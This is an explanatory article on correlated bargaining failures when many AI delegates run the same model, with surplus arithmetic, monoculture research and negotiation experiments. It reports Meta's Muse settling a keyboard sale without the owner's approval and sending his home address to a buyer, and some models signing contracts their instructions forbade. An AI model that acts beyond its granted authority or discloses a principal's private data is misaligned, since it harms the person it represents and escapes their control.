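# Correlated bargaining failures when many AI delegates run the same model

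## Delegated bargaining and shared models

A correlated bargaining failure occurs when many AI agents, each negotiating for a different person or firm, make the same mistake because they run the same model. Human negotiators tend to make different mistakes. One buyer gives in too quickly and another holds out too long, so their errors partly cancel out across a market. If a single model bargains for thousands of buyers, the errors may all go in the same direction, and a habit that would be a minor flaw in one negotiator can then set the terms for a whole market.

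Delegating a negotiation means authorising someone else to make and answer offers and to settle. House sellers do this with estate agents, and litigants with lawyers. The principal is the person or firm being represented, and a delegate is an AI agent with authority to negotiate and settle for a principal. A delegate today is usually a large language model (a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce text) with instructions, a means of sending messages and perhaps a way to pay. In *The Coasean Singularity*, a survey chapter on the economics of AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect people to use AI agents for much the same reasons they use human ones: the agent's time is cheaper, the agent is better at the task, or the principal would rather stay out of sight.

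The delegate needs a brief, and the most important number in it is the reservation value, the worst price the principal should accept before walking away. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while someone buying one may care about dozens of things and struggle to list them, so the seller's brief is easier to write. A bad brief can lead to a bad deal, but briefs differ between principals, and so do the mistakes they cause. The errors that matter for a correlated failure come from the model itself and occur regardless of who wrote the brief.

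### A seller at 60 and a buyer at 100

Suppose an item costs its seller 60 and is worth 100 to a buyer. These amounts are their reservation values, and the difference of 40 is the surplus that any deal divides between them. At a price of 80, each side gains 20, while at 70 the seller gains 10 and the buyer gains 30. Neither side knows the other's reservation value, so they have to negotiate the price.

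Each side now sends a delegate. A soft delegate accepts as little as 20% of the surplus, or 8, while a hard one insists on 80%, or 32.

| Delegate | Prices it accepts | Least its principal gains |
|---|---|---|
| Soft seller | 68 or more | 8 |
| Hard seller | 92 or more | 32 |
| Soft buyer | 92 or less | 8 |
| Hard buyer | 68 or less | 32 |

Two soft delegates can agree on any price from 68 to 92, and their softness doesn't favour either end of that range. If a soft seller meets a hard buyer, the only price both accept is 68, and the buyer's side takes 32 of the 40. If a hard seller meets a soft buyer, the price is 92 and the seller's side takes 32. Two hard delegates make no deal and lose the whole 40, because the seller wants at least 92 and the buyer will pay at most 68.

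That last outcome is an impasse, meaning that the two sides fail to agree although a deal would have benefited both. If the buyer had valued the item at 50, walking away would have been correct. Exploitation occurs when a counterpart takes more of the surplus, or more than the whole surplus, because of a delegate's error. The soft seller who ends up at 68 suffers the milder kind. A very naive delegate might let a persuasive buyer talk it down to 55, in which case the buyer gains 45 from a surplus of 40 and the seller loses 5.

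A lean is a systematic bargaining tendency shared by delegates running the same model. A soft lean is a tendency to concede, disclose or settle too readily, and a hard lean is a tendency to demand too much or refuse acceptable terms. A lean shows up as an average over many negotiations, so one bad deal is not evidence of it. It may be much less consistent than a fixed threshold, since a real delegate's demands can shift with what the other side writes. The 20% and 80% are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements.

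Principals have a reason to choose hard delegates, since a hard seller does well against a soft buyer. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, trace this argument to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that a principal can gain by delegating to someone with different incentives, often someone less desperate to reach agreement. There are practical limits on the temperament a principal can hire in a human agent, but these loosen with AI agents because a designer can, in theory, choose their preferences freely. Hadfield and Koh suggest modelling this as a two-stage game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain over the surplus. They worry about a "race to the bottom". In the example, a seller who expects a soft buyer should send a hard delegate and collect 92, but if the buyer reasons the same way and also sends a hard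 delegate, neither side collects anything.

In that game, though, the tough bargaining is deliberate. A principal who delegates to an AI model also acquires the model's bargaining tendency, and may do so without wanting it or knowing about it.

### What "the same model" can mean

Hadfield and Koh describe several layers in an AI agent. The base model learns to predict text, and fine-tuning trains it further to adjust its behaviour. Filters and system prompts come next, the latter being standing instructions, generally hidden, that a supplier adds to whatever the user types. A bias could enter at any of these layers, so when two delegates run "the same model", it matters which layers they share.

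In the strictest sense, two delegates run the same model when they have identical weights, the numbers that training fixes and that determine how a model responds to its input. Such delegates can still produce different sentences, because their briefs and conversations differ and text generation usually involves some randomness, but they start from the same tendencies. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agent providers that build their own foundation models (large general-purpose models used as a base for many applications), such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from providers that customise somebody else's, such as Decagon, Harvey and Sierra. Delegates from two rival brands may therefore negotiate with each other using the same weights, and their customers would have no obvious way of telling. Customising can also change the weights, especially where a developer releases them for anyone to download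 and modify, and the resulting model is then related to the original but not identical to it.

A looser sense covers one vendor's family of models, in various sizes and versions. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, show how easily a product can move from the strict sense to the looser one. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a system in November 2026 that routes different Dots tasks to different underlying models, to use less computing power than its GPT-6 Astra model needs. Tasks began to run on GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed within weeks. Two people with the same subscription may well have agents running on different weights at the same time. Only experiments can settle whether models in one family bargain alike.

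"The same model" may also mean the same agent product under different instructions, as with Pactum, which sells software for negotiating with suppliers. According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, each customer sets rules and thresholds before a campaign starts, which can differ by region, category or business unit, and anything outside the limits goes to a human team. These limits restrict how far a lean can go but don't remove it. With a ceiling of 90, the soft buyer in the example can no longer pay 92, but it may still concede up to 90 every time a seller pushes.

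Technical separation between agents does little to prevent correlated errors. Meta's personal agent, Muse, gives each user an isolated virtual machine so that agents cannot reach one another (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). That is a sensible protection for private data, and it makes direct collusion harder. But Muse runs on a model that Meta calls Muse Spark, and two agents running on the same model can err in the same direction without any contact.

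### Who delegates bargaining now

Large buyers were the first to delegate bargaining to AI. By April 2021, according to Fortune (2021), Pactum was using a chatbot to automate contract negotiations for some of the world's largest corporations, including Walmart. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* explains that hiring enough human buyers to negotiate with these small suppliers would have cost more than the extra value they could win. A chatbot lowers that cost. The suppliers were still represented by people, so only the buyers delegated their bargaining to AI.

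The authority given to such systems varies widely. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, sort them into three stages. An assisted system drafts terms and flags risks but sends nothing to the other party. A semi-autonomous system can accept pre-approved clauses or move prices within set limits, but people make the critical decisions. A fully autonomous system handles the whole negotiation within guardrails. Their example of full autonomy is again Walmart, which lets AI settle replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, by contrast, a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom used semi-autonomous systems to negotiate maintenance and operations contracts.

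Press accounts often blur these stages. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) lists Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone together as companies running AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms. That may be accurate, and practice may have changed in the intervening year, but a contract can bind both parties whether or not a person approved it. Human approval matters for correlated failure because a person who reads each agreement might notice that the last forty all came out at 68. Revilla and Saenz cite a forecast from the research firm Gartner that half of all companies will use AI tools to help negotiate supplier contracts by 2027, but that would include companies whose software only drafts the emails.

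The figures on scale come mainly from the vendor, Pactum. *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* reports that Pactum has more than 50 global enterprise customers with $55 billion of spending under management. It also reports typical cost reductions of 1% to 7% and says that one customer, Honeywell, has had over 2,500 autonomous negotiations and a 10% improvement in payment terms. Spending under management is surely much larger than the spending that a machine negotiated. Even so, thousands of negotiations for a single customer are far more than any human buyer could conduct, and enough for a small, consistent bias to add up to a substantial sum.

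Consumers have had delegates for only a few months. On September 8, 2026, Meta announced Muse, an agent that books, buys and negotiates. It has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, gives a US release date of September 22 and a total of 3 million downloads.

The same article describes what may be the best-known consumer negotiation by an AI so far. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a used keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, sent the buyer Robb's address and, when the buyer arrived, replied that it was there. Robb was not at home and did not know about the sale. Most of the attention went to the address. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), for instance, treats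 the case as a lesson about privacy. But Robb also complained that Muse had negotiated without asking and had accepted lowball offers, which is how a soft lean would look to a seller.

It is weak evidence of one, however. 华尔街见闻's *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, a Chinese account of the sale, gives the asking price as 15 Canadian dollars, so there was little to bargain over. It also reports that David Singleton of Meta said Muse had generally been following direct instructions in similar cases reported earlier, and that it asks for permission when it needs to. Without knowing exactly what Robb authorised, nobody can tell how much of Muse's behaviour came from the model and how much from Robb's instructions. One sale also cannot show whether Muse would have treated a million other sellers the same way.

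OpenAI's Dots are a less clear case of delegated bargaining. They launched in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month, and on December 2 OpenAI extended them to those paying $20. They can send emails and make purchases, which is technically enough to negotiate for a user. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises more modest uses: looking for a better deal when an internet bill goes up, or noticing that a television is now $300 cheaper, checking the shop's price-match policy and starting a refund request once the user approves. US subscribers can approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

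News about "AI agents that buy things" usually concerns shopping agents, which choose among offers at prices somebody else has fixed. Negotiating agents make or answer offers that can change the price. KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* describes tools Walmart introduced in October 2026 that let outside agents shop and complete transactions for customers. Shopping agents can also have correlated faults. Manic (2026), in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, notes that Walmart decides which products the assistant Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks the list. But a shopping agent that faces a posted price of 92 can only accept or reject it. It cannot make concessions, so it has no soft or hard lean that could affect how a surplus is divided. Walmart uses machines to bargain with its suppliers,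 but it posts prices to its customers' agents.

### How concentrated the underlying models are

A model monoculture is a market in which one model, or a few similar ones, makes most of the decisions. Whether bargaining is heading towards one is harder to establish than the adoption of any particular product. The best independent evidence is indirect. Shahidi and colleagues observe that foundation models underlie nearly all agents and that training one carries high fixed costs, which tends to keep the number of suppliers down. If agent providers find that they must build their own models to succeed, the chapter argues, concentration among them will probably mirror the concentration that already exists in the foundation model industry. It leaves open whether that condition holds, and it gives no market shares. (One of the five economists behind it works for Amazon, though the chapter presents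 its views as the authors' own.)

If the condition fails, and specialist firms keep customising other companies' models, there could be many brands of delegate. This would do little to spread the risk if most of the brands rented the same two or three models, even though the market would look diverse to a customer comparing products.

The relevant measure is the share of negotiations, by value, that runs on each set of model weights, counted separately for buyers and sellers. The adoption figures above do not measure this. Pactum counts enterprises and spending, and its customer page does not name the model that negotiates. Muse downloads point to a single named model, but they include people who only wanted to book a restaurant. The number of Dots subscribers would overstate how many share a set of weights, because of the routing. Product shares can therefore overstate or understate how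 many negotiations run on the same model, so they are not enough to establish whether a monoculture exists.

### Two faults and one model

A principal choosing one delegate for one negotiation would want to avoid both extreme aggression and extreme warmth. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that aggressive agents could sometimes secure strong terms when they reached a deal, but were more likely to end in impasse. Warm agents were better at keeping the other side negotiating, but to do well they also had to argue for their own interests.

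Sharing a model changes whom a delegate is likely to meet. Hadfield and Koh give the conditions under which AI shoppers' mistakes would not distort market prices: each consumer must be too small to move the price, and the mistakes must average out to zero and be independent of one another. A shared lean towards soft or hard bargaining violates both conditions on mistakes, because it pushes every delegate's mistakes in the same direction. Soft delegates can trade with their own copies without trouble, but lose out when they meet an outlier, a bargainer whose behaviour differs from that of the dominant model. Hard delegates do well against soft ones but reach no deal with their own copies. As one model's share of a market grows, copies meet more often and outliers become rarer, but each outlier also finds more delegates with the same weakness. These effects leave open whether sharing a model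 makes softness or hardness the worse fault.

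## How a shared lean becomes a market-wide error

Suppose that 10,000 buyers send delegates to bargain with sellers who speak for themselves. Score each deal by the percentage of the surplus that goes to the buyer, so that an even split scores 50. The score is then a sum:

outcome of a deal = market average + lean of the buyer's model + noise

The market average is the average result buyers would get across all the models that might plausibly have come to run this market. A model's lean is its difference from that average, positive if the model bargains hard and negative if it bargains soft. Noise covers whatever is particular to one deal, such as the brief, the seller's temperament and the randomness of text generation.

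### What averaging removes

The standard deviation of the mean of all 10,000 outcomes measures how far that mean is likely to stray from the market average. A standard deviation gives the size of a typical deviation. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

Take the noise first. If each deal's noise has variance W and the deals are independent, the sum of N noises has variance N × W. Dividing the sum by N to get a mean divides the variance by N², which leaves W ÷ N. Leans behave differently. A model with a share s of the deals contributes s times its lean to the mean, and therefore s² times V, the variance of leans. Adding up the models, and assuming that their leans are independent of one another, gives:

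variance of the market mean = V × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …) + W ÷ N

The number of deals appears only in the second term. A busier market averages out more of the noise but none of the lean.

For illustration, if leans have a standard deviation of 12 points and noise has a standard deviation of 20 points, then V is 144 and W is 400. These are round figures, not measurements.

| Market of 10,000 deals | Sum of squared shares | Variance of the mean | Typical deviation |
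|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 144.04 | 12.0 points |
| Ten equally popular models | 0.1 | 14.44 | 3.8 points |
| A separate lean for every delegate | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.2 points |

For the item worth 60 to its seller and 100 to its buyer, 12 percent of the surplus is 4.80. If all the buyers' delegates ran a single model that conceded that much extra, the average price would rise from 80 to 84.80 and the buyers would lose 48,000 in total. If the delegates were split among ten models, the buyers' typical total gain or loss would be about 15,000, and if each delegate leaned independently, it would be under 1,000.

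An individual buyer would not notice which of these three markets they were in, because a single deal typically lands about 23 points from the market average in all of them. Each deal combines one lean with one draw of random noise, so the difference between the markets is visible only in the total across deals.

Because the shares are squared, a dominant model also counts for more than its share suggests. If one model handles 70% of the deals and thirty others handle 1% each, the market would look competitive, but the typical deviation would be 8.4 points, about the same as with two equal models.

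There is some evidence that AI errors divide into a fixed part and an independent part. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on 15 small models making Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average, with correlations between -0.01 and 0.03. Averaging repeated answers therefore reduces the scatter, but it does not correct any error in the model's average.

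### Why everyone might choose the same model

The formula treats the shares as fixed, but principals choose their models, and each has good reason to pick the one that performs best. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this can leave everyone worse off even if the popular choice is the most accurate.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that its rival can also use. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. In their example, if one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its own evaluator, they hire A and B. If both use the algorithm, the first hires A and the second hires C, the next name on the same list. An independent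 evaluator's first choice is often better than the algorithm's second choice, even if the evaluator is somewhat less accurate overall.

Kleinberg and Raghavan studied two firms that hire in turn, each using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm they share. They proved that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would adopt whatever the other did, even though the firms would hire better people on average if both kept their evaluators. The first condition is that an independent first choice is better on average than a shared second choice. The second is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm ahead of it is less accurate.

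If an algorithm is just accurate enough to make up for the lost second opinion, a firm whose rival already uses it gains nothing by adopting it too. But its adoption hurts the rival, which is now more likely to find the best candidate gone. With a slightly better algorithm, each firm gains a little by adopting but hurts its rival more, so both adopt and both end up worse off. The paper compares this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow down all the traffic.

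The loss can be small. In one of their cases, with three candidates, welfare (the total quality of the people hired) falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's expected result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. Later work on hiring is also fairly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare loss in a related market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) finds that welfare can improve drastically if firms respond strategically to the shared algorithm instead of following it.

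Two people haggling over one item have no runner-up to fall back on, so the hiring loss doesn't carry over directly to bargaining. The incentive still applies, because a principal comparing models will probably look at how each performs in a single negotiation, which leaves out any harm that one more copy does to everyone else.

### Failing the same person everywhere

Kleinberg and Raghavan consider the harm to the firms. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) consider the people whom the algorithms judge. They use the term outcome homogenization for when the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it by dividing the observed rate at which all the decision-makers fail the same person by the rate that would occur if they failed people independently.

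Suppose three buyers' delegates each wrongly refuse one seller in five. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly refuse a given seller 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always refuse the same sellers, this will happen 20% of the time, or 25 times as often, even though each buyer's own error rate is still one in five. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes how an applicant in this position seems to have several tries at an opportunity but has closer to one.

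Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether shared components cause homogenization. They trained sets of models on credit and census data, giving the models in each set either the same records or separate records from the same source. The error rates were nearly identical, but when models shared records, there were generally more people whom every model got wrong. Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. Image classifiers built on one such model, CLIP, were less homogeneous than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

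When researchers built text classifiers on a single language model, outcomes were most homogeneous if they left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. Adjusting less than 0.1% of the model's weights reduced homogenization about as much as adjusting all of them. Two vendors that customise the same rented model could therefore end up with noticeably different delegates after very small changes, and the proportion of weights the delegates share would be a poor guide to how alike they are. However, these findings come from 2022 classifiers that did not negotiate.

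### The defence of monoculture

Raghavan has since defended monoculture with the philosopher Brian Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They respond to the usual objection, that a shared algorithm shuts people out, by arguing that it doesn't increase the number of people shut out. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however firms rank the applicants.

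For example, if three candidates compete for one job at each of two firms, and every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up without a job, whether or not the firms share a ranking. With a shared ranking, a given candidate comes last in two of the six possible orders. With separate rankings, that candidate is left without a job in 12 of the 36 combinations. Even when the firms share a ranking, a candidate rejected by the first firm can still be hired by the second, because the first firm's favourite is no longer available.

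They are also not convinced that monoculture encourages gaming, meaning efforts to raise a score without raising quality. A single algorithm gives everyone the same target, but if there are many algorithms, a candidate can pick one firm and game only that firm's algorithm.

Hedden and Raghavan concede more on information, because independent evaluators together have more information than any one of them has. They propose an ensemble, a single algorithm that averages the judgments of many. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, the ensemble picked the best people, separate algorithms did nearly as well, and an ordinary monoculture did clearly worse. In the arithmetic above, if every delegate used the average of ten independent models, the market mean would typically deviate by 3.8 points, the same as with ten separate models. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such ensembles are always practical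 to build.

The argument about exclusion is much weaker for bargaining, because it depends on a fixed number of jobs. A firm that turns down one candidate hires another, but a delegate that turns down a deal may not make a different one, and when two hard delegates fail to agree, nobody gets their surplus of 40. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, separate algorithms would give more people a chance of a job. They set this case aside because it assumes that the number of jobs can change. But the number of deals in a market can change, and a delegate that accepts any price above 92 applies such a threshold. Their argument does fit some sales. A house with thirty bidders will probably sell, and a fault that the bidders' delegates share will then affect who buys it and at what price.

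When the number of places is not fixed, Hedden and Raghavan rely more on competition. If every film award used the same ranking, nobody would watch the later ceremonies, so their organisers would have a reason to choose differently. Principals could likewise switch to a less common model.

Telling delegates to differ from one another may not be enough to prevent a shared error. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet, and in one condition rewarded them for giving a different answer from another player of the same kind. In that condition, two people matched 3.5% of the time and two copies of one model matched 27% of the time, even though the models often noted in their written reasoning that they needed an obscure answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because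 naming a city is very different from negotiating a contract.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that the best objection to a monoculture is that it explores too little. Suppose everyone chooses whichever of two options has the better record so far. An unlucky start can make the better option look worse, and then nobody tries it again. They proved that, over a long enough period, separate groups that learn independently are more likely to find the better option than one group that pools its information. Their proof assumes that anyone can choose any option regardless of what others choose, which is unrealistic for job candidates but quite realistic for bargaining tactics, since any number of delegates can open with a low offer. If a model never holds out, nobody learns what holding out would have earned. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a little randomness, or a few principals with unusual tastes,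 may be enough to prevent this.

### When correlation makes the average worse

Correlation alone does not increase the average amount of harm. Suppose each of 10,000 delegates has a 1% chance of failing badly in any month. If the failures are independent, about 100 delegates fail every month, rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. If the delegates all fail together, all 10,000 fail in one month out of a hundred and none fail in the other months. Both cases average 100 failures a month, so if every failure does the same amount of harm, the average harm is also the same. A principal who cares only about the average result of their own deals has no reason to prefer one market to the other.

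That changes if losses grow faster than the number of failures. A manufacturer whose delegate fails to agree terms with one supplier can buy from another, but its production line stops if the talks with every supplier fail in the same week. As an extreme example, suppose the total loss rises with the square of the number of failures. The average square is about 10,100 if the failures are independent and 1,000,000 if they are simultaneous, roughly a hundred times as much.

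Total losses can also level off as more delegates fail at once, in which case simultaneous failures do less harm than the same number spread out over time. Ten thousand identical complaints in one month may get a fault repaired when a hundred scattered ones would not. Hedden and Raghavan similarly think discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm produces all the outcomes.

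The average also rises if people cause failures deliberately. Someone looking for a phrase that makes delegates concede will try the most common model first, so the 1% failure rate may increase with a model's share. When both sides of a deal run the same model, they share its lean, which can also change the average outcome.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated stock markets that mixed traders running on a language model with traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every AI trader commentary claiming that the stated fair value was 25–30% too high. With this commentary, adding AI traders increased pricing errors, and in a market made up entirely of them, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as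 it did with random traders alone. The AI traders were equally alike in both experiments, and their similarity helped or hurt depending on whether the information they shared was accurate.

### Ten vendors may not be ten models

The 3.8-point figure for ten models assumes that their leans are independent. The leans of models from different companies may be correlated, since the models learn from overlapping data by similar methods.

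Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with four possible answers to each question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. A customer who split their negotiations between two such models would gain almost no protection against shared errors.

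Using several models is still better than using one. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random, though some of them may have been unsuitable. The rate was only somewhat higher when all the firms used models from one company, and much higher when they all used the same model. But in a separate simulation with a fixed number of jobs, the applicants who were hired got jobs at firms they liked better when all the firms used a single model, in line with Hedden and Raghavan's defence.

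It is possible to convert such correlations into an effective number of independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The formula for k models with average correlation r is:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For Kohli's panel, this gives 2.2, compared with 5.8 for human annotators, whose errors are also correlated. If the leans of ten equally popular bargaining models were as correlated as the judges' errors, the ten would count as about 2.2 independent models, and the market mean would typically deviate by 8.1 points instead of 3.8. With an unlimited number of vendors, the typical deviation would still be 7.5 points.

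Other tests suggest that buying from different companies may not help much. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and found that models with higher general capability behaved more alike, while having the same provider made no significant difference. They estimate that averaging over such models, however many, would remove only about half the variance of a single one. In the Fermi estimates, the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values, and models from one family were not noticeably closer to each other than to the rest. Vendors can also have similar automated rules. In a simulation of AI wealth advice, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) reports that spreading clients over more providers did not reduce market-wide selling, but making the providers' rules less alike did.

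AI delegates bargain in open-ended text, not multiple-choice answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected responses to 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar they were in meaning. The average similarity between responses from different models was 71% to 82%, and some models produced the same phrases word for word. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores exaggerate the similarity. Two answers to the same request score about 70% even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, but neither team compared the models with people. Two delegates can also write nearly identical emails but ask for very different prices.

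The studies of correlated errors show mainly that different models react alike, not that they are equally soft or hard on average. A correlation ignores any constant difference between two models. If one delegate always demanded 12 points more than another, but both became tougher and softer in the same situations, their demands would still be perfectly correlated. Ten models that react alike could therefore have leans that largely cancel out across a market. But a seller who discovered what makes one of them concede might find that it works on the other nine.

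## How alike delegates on one model bargain

A shared tendency can distort a market only if delegates on the same model bargain alike, whoever they represent. If their briefs influence them more than the model does, they may differ as much as human negotiators do. Experiments support both views, largely because researchers have held different things constant.

### Nine models and one supply contract

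Isolating the effect of the model requires giving different models the same brief. Liang and Xu (2026) did this in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations.

In each negotiation, a buyer and a seller had to agree on the quantity and total payment for a supply contract. The seller made each unit for 30, and the buyer resold it for 60. The buyer knew whether demand would be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), but the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. If demand was high, the best order was 80 units. The buyer could expect to sell about 76 of them, because demand sometimes fell short, so sales would bring in about 4,560. The goods cost 2,400 to make, which left a surplus of about 2,160. If demand was low, the surplus was about 960.

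The two delegates took turns making offers, each with a short message, for up to ten rounds, and earned nothing if they failed to agree. Liang and Xu gave each side a discount factor, which multiplies its profit once for every round after the first. A buyer with a factor of 0.9 who settles in the third round keeps 81% of the profit, and one with a factor of 0.4 keeps 16%. A higher factor means more patience. Both delegates knew both factors.

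The rules are precise enough that Liang and Xu could compare the models with ideal bargainers in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each side makes the best offers it can given its beliefs about the other, and revises those beliefs as offers come in. These bargainers would settle after 1.25 rounds on average.

In self-play, where two copies of one model negotiate with each other, they reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus, before any deduction for delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, and the delay cost another 21% to 34% of that surplus, depending on the discount factors. Liang and Xu treat the cost of delay as a stress test because it is somewhat artificial. A round takes seconds, and few principals would lose a tenth of their profit in that time.

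The models differed sharply in how often they signed contracts that lost money for one side, which their instructions forbade. Liang and Xu sorted the models into three tiers. The flagship models never signed such a contract, the mid-tier models did so 0.6% of the time, and the baseline models did so 19.2% of the time. Two older baseline models, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), accounted for nearly all of these contracts. The remaining baseline model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, had a rate of 2.9%. It can reason through a problem before answering, as the mid-tier and flagship models do.

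GPT-4o-mini also tended to err in the same direction. In 33.9% of cases the buyer lost money, usually by paying more than the goods could be expected to earn. If every buyer and seller in a market had used this model with this brief, about a third of the buyers would have overpaid without any deception by the sellers, which is a clear example of correlated failure. But GPT-4o-mini was released in 2024, and the newer models in the experiment hardly ever made this mistake, so the result is a poor guide to what a current delegate would get wrong.

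### Deals that favour one side

A model that never signs a loss-making contract can still divide the surplus unevenly. These are the buyer's average shares when each model bargained with a copy of itself:

| Company | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% (GPT-5.2) | 42% (GPT-5-mini) | 40% (GPT-4o-mini) | 40% |
| Google | 54% (Gemini-3-Pro) | 51% (Gemini-3-Flash) | 44% (Gemini-2.5-Flash) | 50% |
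| Alibaba | 91% (Qwen3-Max) | 67% (Qwen3-32B) | 53% (Qwen2.5-14B) | 70% |

A side lean is a tendency for deals between copies of one model to favour buyers or sellers. For the item worth 60 to its seller and 100 to its buyer, the buyer gets 40% of the surplus at a price of 84, 50% at 80, and 70% at 72. With Qwen3-Max on both sides, the price would be below 64.

A side lean, or uneven split, means that the model bargains differently depending on whether its brief makes it the buyer or the seller. If it conceded equally readily in both roles, the buyer's concessions would offset the seller's and the split would be near the middle. The same would be true if it held out equally stubbornly in both roles, though there might be fewer deals.

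Softness and a lean toward one side therefore harm different people. A soft delegate loses to outliers, so its principal is at risk only when there are outliers, whereas a lean toward buyers or sellers does harm even without them. If every buyer and seller in a market used Qwen3-Max, sellers as a group would keep about 9% of the surplus, even though they used the same model as the buyers.

Half is not quite the right yardstick for these shares, because Liang and Xu's discount factors were not balanced. They used four pairs. The buyer was the less patient side in two of them and the seller in one, and in the fourth both had a factor of 0.9. Impatience weakens a bargainer. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, in which both sides know everything, the side that makes the first offer gets this share of the surplus:

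first proposer's share = (1 − other side's factor) ÷ (1 − product of the two factors)

A buyer with a factor of 0.9 who opens against a seller with a factor of 0.4 should get 94%. If the seller opens, the buyer should get 0.9 times that, or 84%. Averaged over all four pairs and both opening orders, the buyer should get about 43%. OpenAI's 40% is therefore close to what two equally capable bargainers should reach, and Qwen3-Max's 91% favors the buyer even more than a comparison with an even split suggests.

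The wording of the instructions may also have contributed. The buyer's instructions described its knowledge of demand as a private advantage, and the seller's described its ignorance as an information disadvantage. A model sensitive to these labels might concede more when it sells. Liang and Xu accept that the shares describe the models' behavior under one set of prompts, not a bargaining tendency independent of the prompt. They also don't know what in the models' training produced the differences.

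### What happens when the models meet each other

Self-play cannot show whether Qwen3-Max is a hard buyer, a soft seller or both, because either would produce the same split. That takes cross-play, negotiation between two different models. Liang and Xu paired the three flagship models in both roles, in 1,440 negotiations, all of which ended in agreement. Combined with the self-play results, they give the buyer's share for every pairing:

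| | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini-3-Pro buys | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max buys | 59% | 61% | 91% |

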